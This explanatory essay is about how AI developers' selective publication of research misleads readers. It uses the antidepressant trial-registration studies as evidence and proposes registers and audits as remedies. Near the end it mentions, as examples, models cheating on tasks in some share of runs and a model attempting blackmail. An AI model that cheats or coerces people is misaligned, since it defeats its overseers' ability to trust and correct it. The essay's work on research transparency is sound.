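When a developer keeps many harmless results secret, its silence is harder to interpret. A developer with something to hide therefore has a reason to like broad secrecy rules, even if it adopted them only to protect its inventions.

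In practice, people tend to be too trusting when someone discloses nothing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough when a sender disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to what they withheld.

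This was a game, and people who follow AI professionally may be more suspicious than the players were. But readers of AI research rarely get the repeated feedback that might teach them to distrust a developer's silence. Someone who assumed in 2021 that Google had no awkward results about its chip-design software learned otherwise only from a leak, and most hidden studies, if there are many, presumably never leak.

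### What a register revealed about antidepressants

Medical researchers have been able to measure selective publication because drug companies have to tell a regulator about their trials in advance.

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use to support its application. It says beforehand how it will measure and analyse the results. Later it submits the results along with the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse themselves. The company can still decline to publish a disappointing trial in a journal, but it can't easily hide the trial from the FDA.

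Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, checked the journals against FDA reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. Turner had once reviewed drugs for the FDA. The team looked for an article matching each trial, first in databases and the references of other articles, and then by asking the companies. If that failed, they sent a certified letter with a deadline.

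| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, but according to the FDA, only 51 percent had. The journals also made the drugs look about a third more effective, with an average benefit over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31.

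Even so, each of the 12 drugs worked better than a placebo when the team combined all of that drug's trials. Selective publication had exaggerated a real benefit, so it would also have been wrong to conclude from the missing trials that antidepressants were useless.

The simple correction does not account for reshaped research, such as the 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success. In each of these trials, the result that the company had planned to treat as the main one was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave more prominence to something else. Suppose a reader knew that 97 percent of the positive trials and 39 percent of the others had been published, but took every article at face value. The reader would see 48 favourable articles and three unfavourable ones, apply the formula, and estimate that 14 percent of the trials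 were unfavourable, when the true figure was 49 percent. Someone who knew an AI developer's exact publication rates could likewise be badly misled if the developer had also changed what the papers said.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. They may also have counted as unpublished a few trials that had appeared only in articles covering several trials. AI developers have less of an excuse than drug companies did if a journal rejects their work, because they often publish research on their own websites.

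Applying these publication rates to AI would be a mistake. They cover only antidepressants, and only tests of whether the drugs work, not whether they do harm. Even among antidepressants, the share of these same trials with unpublished results ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67 percent for bupropion, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. If two antidepressants can differ that much, a figure for Google's chip research would reveal little about OpenAI's research on jobs.

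### Whether AI needs a register

In the years around the first comparison, journals and lawmakers made trials harder to hide. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that they would publish only trials registered beforehand, and registrations rose by 73 percent over five months in 2005. A 2007 American law required companies to register many trials publicly.

In a follow-up to the first study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Companies or their researchers had accurately published 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials, or 47 percent. The rate for the older drugs was 11 percent by the follow-up's count, which differs slightly from the first study's. All 15 successful trials were published, so some bias remained.

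Turner and colleagues thought that the new rules had probably played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it anyway. They also found that the authorities enforced the law weakly, leaving more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. Many journals that supposedly required registration kept publishing trials registered late or not at all.

A register of AI research would at least settle whether a study existed, which is often the first thing people argue about. It would need to list each study's question, method and start date, and someone other than the developer would have to keep it. The OpenAI and MIT team publicly registered their questions about ChatGPT and loneliness, which shows that developers can register individual studies.

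Getting developers to register every study would be difficult. The FDA can insist on registration because a drug company needs the agency's approval, but a developer can generally release a chatbot without asking anyone. If registration were voluntary, the companies that most need watching could leave out any study that looked likely to go badly. Developers also run far more small tests than drug companies run trials, and a full list would be too long for anyone to read. A sensible rule might cover only studies above a certain size that examine harm to users.

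Turner and colleagues prefer a different remedy, Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and makes a preliminary decision to publish before anyone has results. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, though few of the major medical ones did. A developer could still withdraw an embarrassing study after a journal had agreed to publish it, but the editors would know it had done so.

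A one-off audit might be easier to arrange than either. Suppose an evaluator with METR's level of access counted every study of users' well-being that a developer had finished over three years. It might find that the developer had published 24 of 30 favourable studies and 6 of 20 unfavourable ones. It could report those four numbers without revealing trade secrets or users' messages. Outsiders would then know *f* and *u* for that subject and could correct the public record. Neither an audit nor a register would catch studies that managers had discouraged people from starting.

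### Allegations are a selected sample too

Alleged cases of developers withholding research are no more representative than the papers developers published. Researchers don't usually contact journalists when a paper passes internal review quickly, and newspapers wouldn't report it if they did.

Readers need to know how many papers a company reviewed to interpret complaints about the ones it blocked, just as they need to know how many studies it finished to interpret its list of publications. Suppose a company reviews 400 papers and unfairly blocks 20 of them, and ten of the authors complain publicly. Anyone who judges the company by those ten stories will think its review process exists to suppress research, although 95 percent of papers got through. The same ten stories could just as easily come from a company that reviewed 40 papers and blocked half of them.

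Allegations can also understate the problem. Contracts and the fear of dismissal keep some people quiet, and someone whose manager talked her out of a study may not think of it as suppression. It isn't clear whether complaints overstate or understate what happened overall, so there is little basis for adjusting confidently in either direction.

Comparing companies by the number of allegations is especially risky. If one company suppresses 10 studies and five cases become public, while another suppresses 30 and two become public, the first will look worse. The evidence against Meta may be so detailed partly because lawsuits and leaks exposed its documents, and other developers could have behaved just as badly.

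Accounts of each case are also selective, since plaintiffs' lawyers quote the most damaging sentences and a company's spokesperson gives the most respectable reasons. But a particular allegation can be checked, unlike a general impression of the company, and being publicised selectively doesn't make it less true. Selection is mainly a reason to discount conclusions about how common suppression is.

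### Which claims need the largest discount

Readers should be most sceptical when a developer's published work seems to show that a product does no harm, because studies they haven't seen could contradict it.

Suppose a study would find nothing wrong with a harmful chatbot 20 percent of the time, and with a harmless one 90 percent of the time. If a company runs one study and publishes it whatever the result, a clean result favours harmlessness by 4.5 to 1. Now suppose the company quietly runs five independent studies and publishes one clean result if it gets any. A harmful chatbot would produce at least one clean result 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and a harmless one almost always would. The published study now favours harmlessness by only about 1.5 to 1. The paper could be identical in both cases, so even an expert who found no fault with it couldn't tell how much to trust it.

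A smaller discount is justified if the developer registered the study in advance or worked with an outside partner who is free to publish, because either makes it harder to run five studies and publish only one.

Rates also need a large discount, since they depend on which tests the developer includes. If a model cheats in 2, 3, 5 and 30 percent of runs on four kinds of task, it cheats in 10 percent on average. Leaving out the last task lowers the average to about 3 percent. Selection can also make a rate too high, since a company that wants to draw attention to a danger may publish the scenario in which its model behaves worst.

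Comparisons between companies' products are at least as vulnerable to selective publication. Suppose two equally good chatbots are compared on 20 tests, and each wins ten by luck. If each company publishes only its wins, both can truthfully advertise that their chatbot won every test they published. Readers who see only one company's results will think its chatbot is clearly better. Comparing developers by how much bad news they publish about themselves is just as misleading. If two companies each have 20 unfavourable findings, and one publishes ten while the other publishes two, the more open company will look five times as dangerous.

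A developer's evidence that something can happen needs the least discount, because a sound demonstration holds whatever other results the developer left unpublished. If Anthropic shows that a model can attempt blackmail, any number of withheld tests in which the model behaved well would change only the estimate of how often it attempts blackmail. The same goes for Google's paper showing that language models can reproduce private data from their training text. Readers still have to check that the experiment was sound, and a single strange answer in a million runs might be a glitch.
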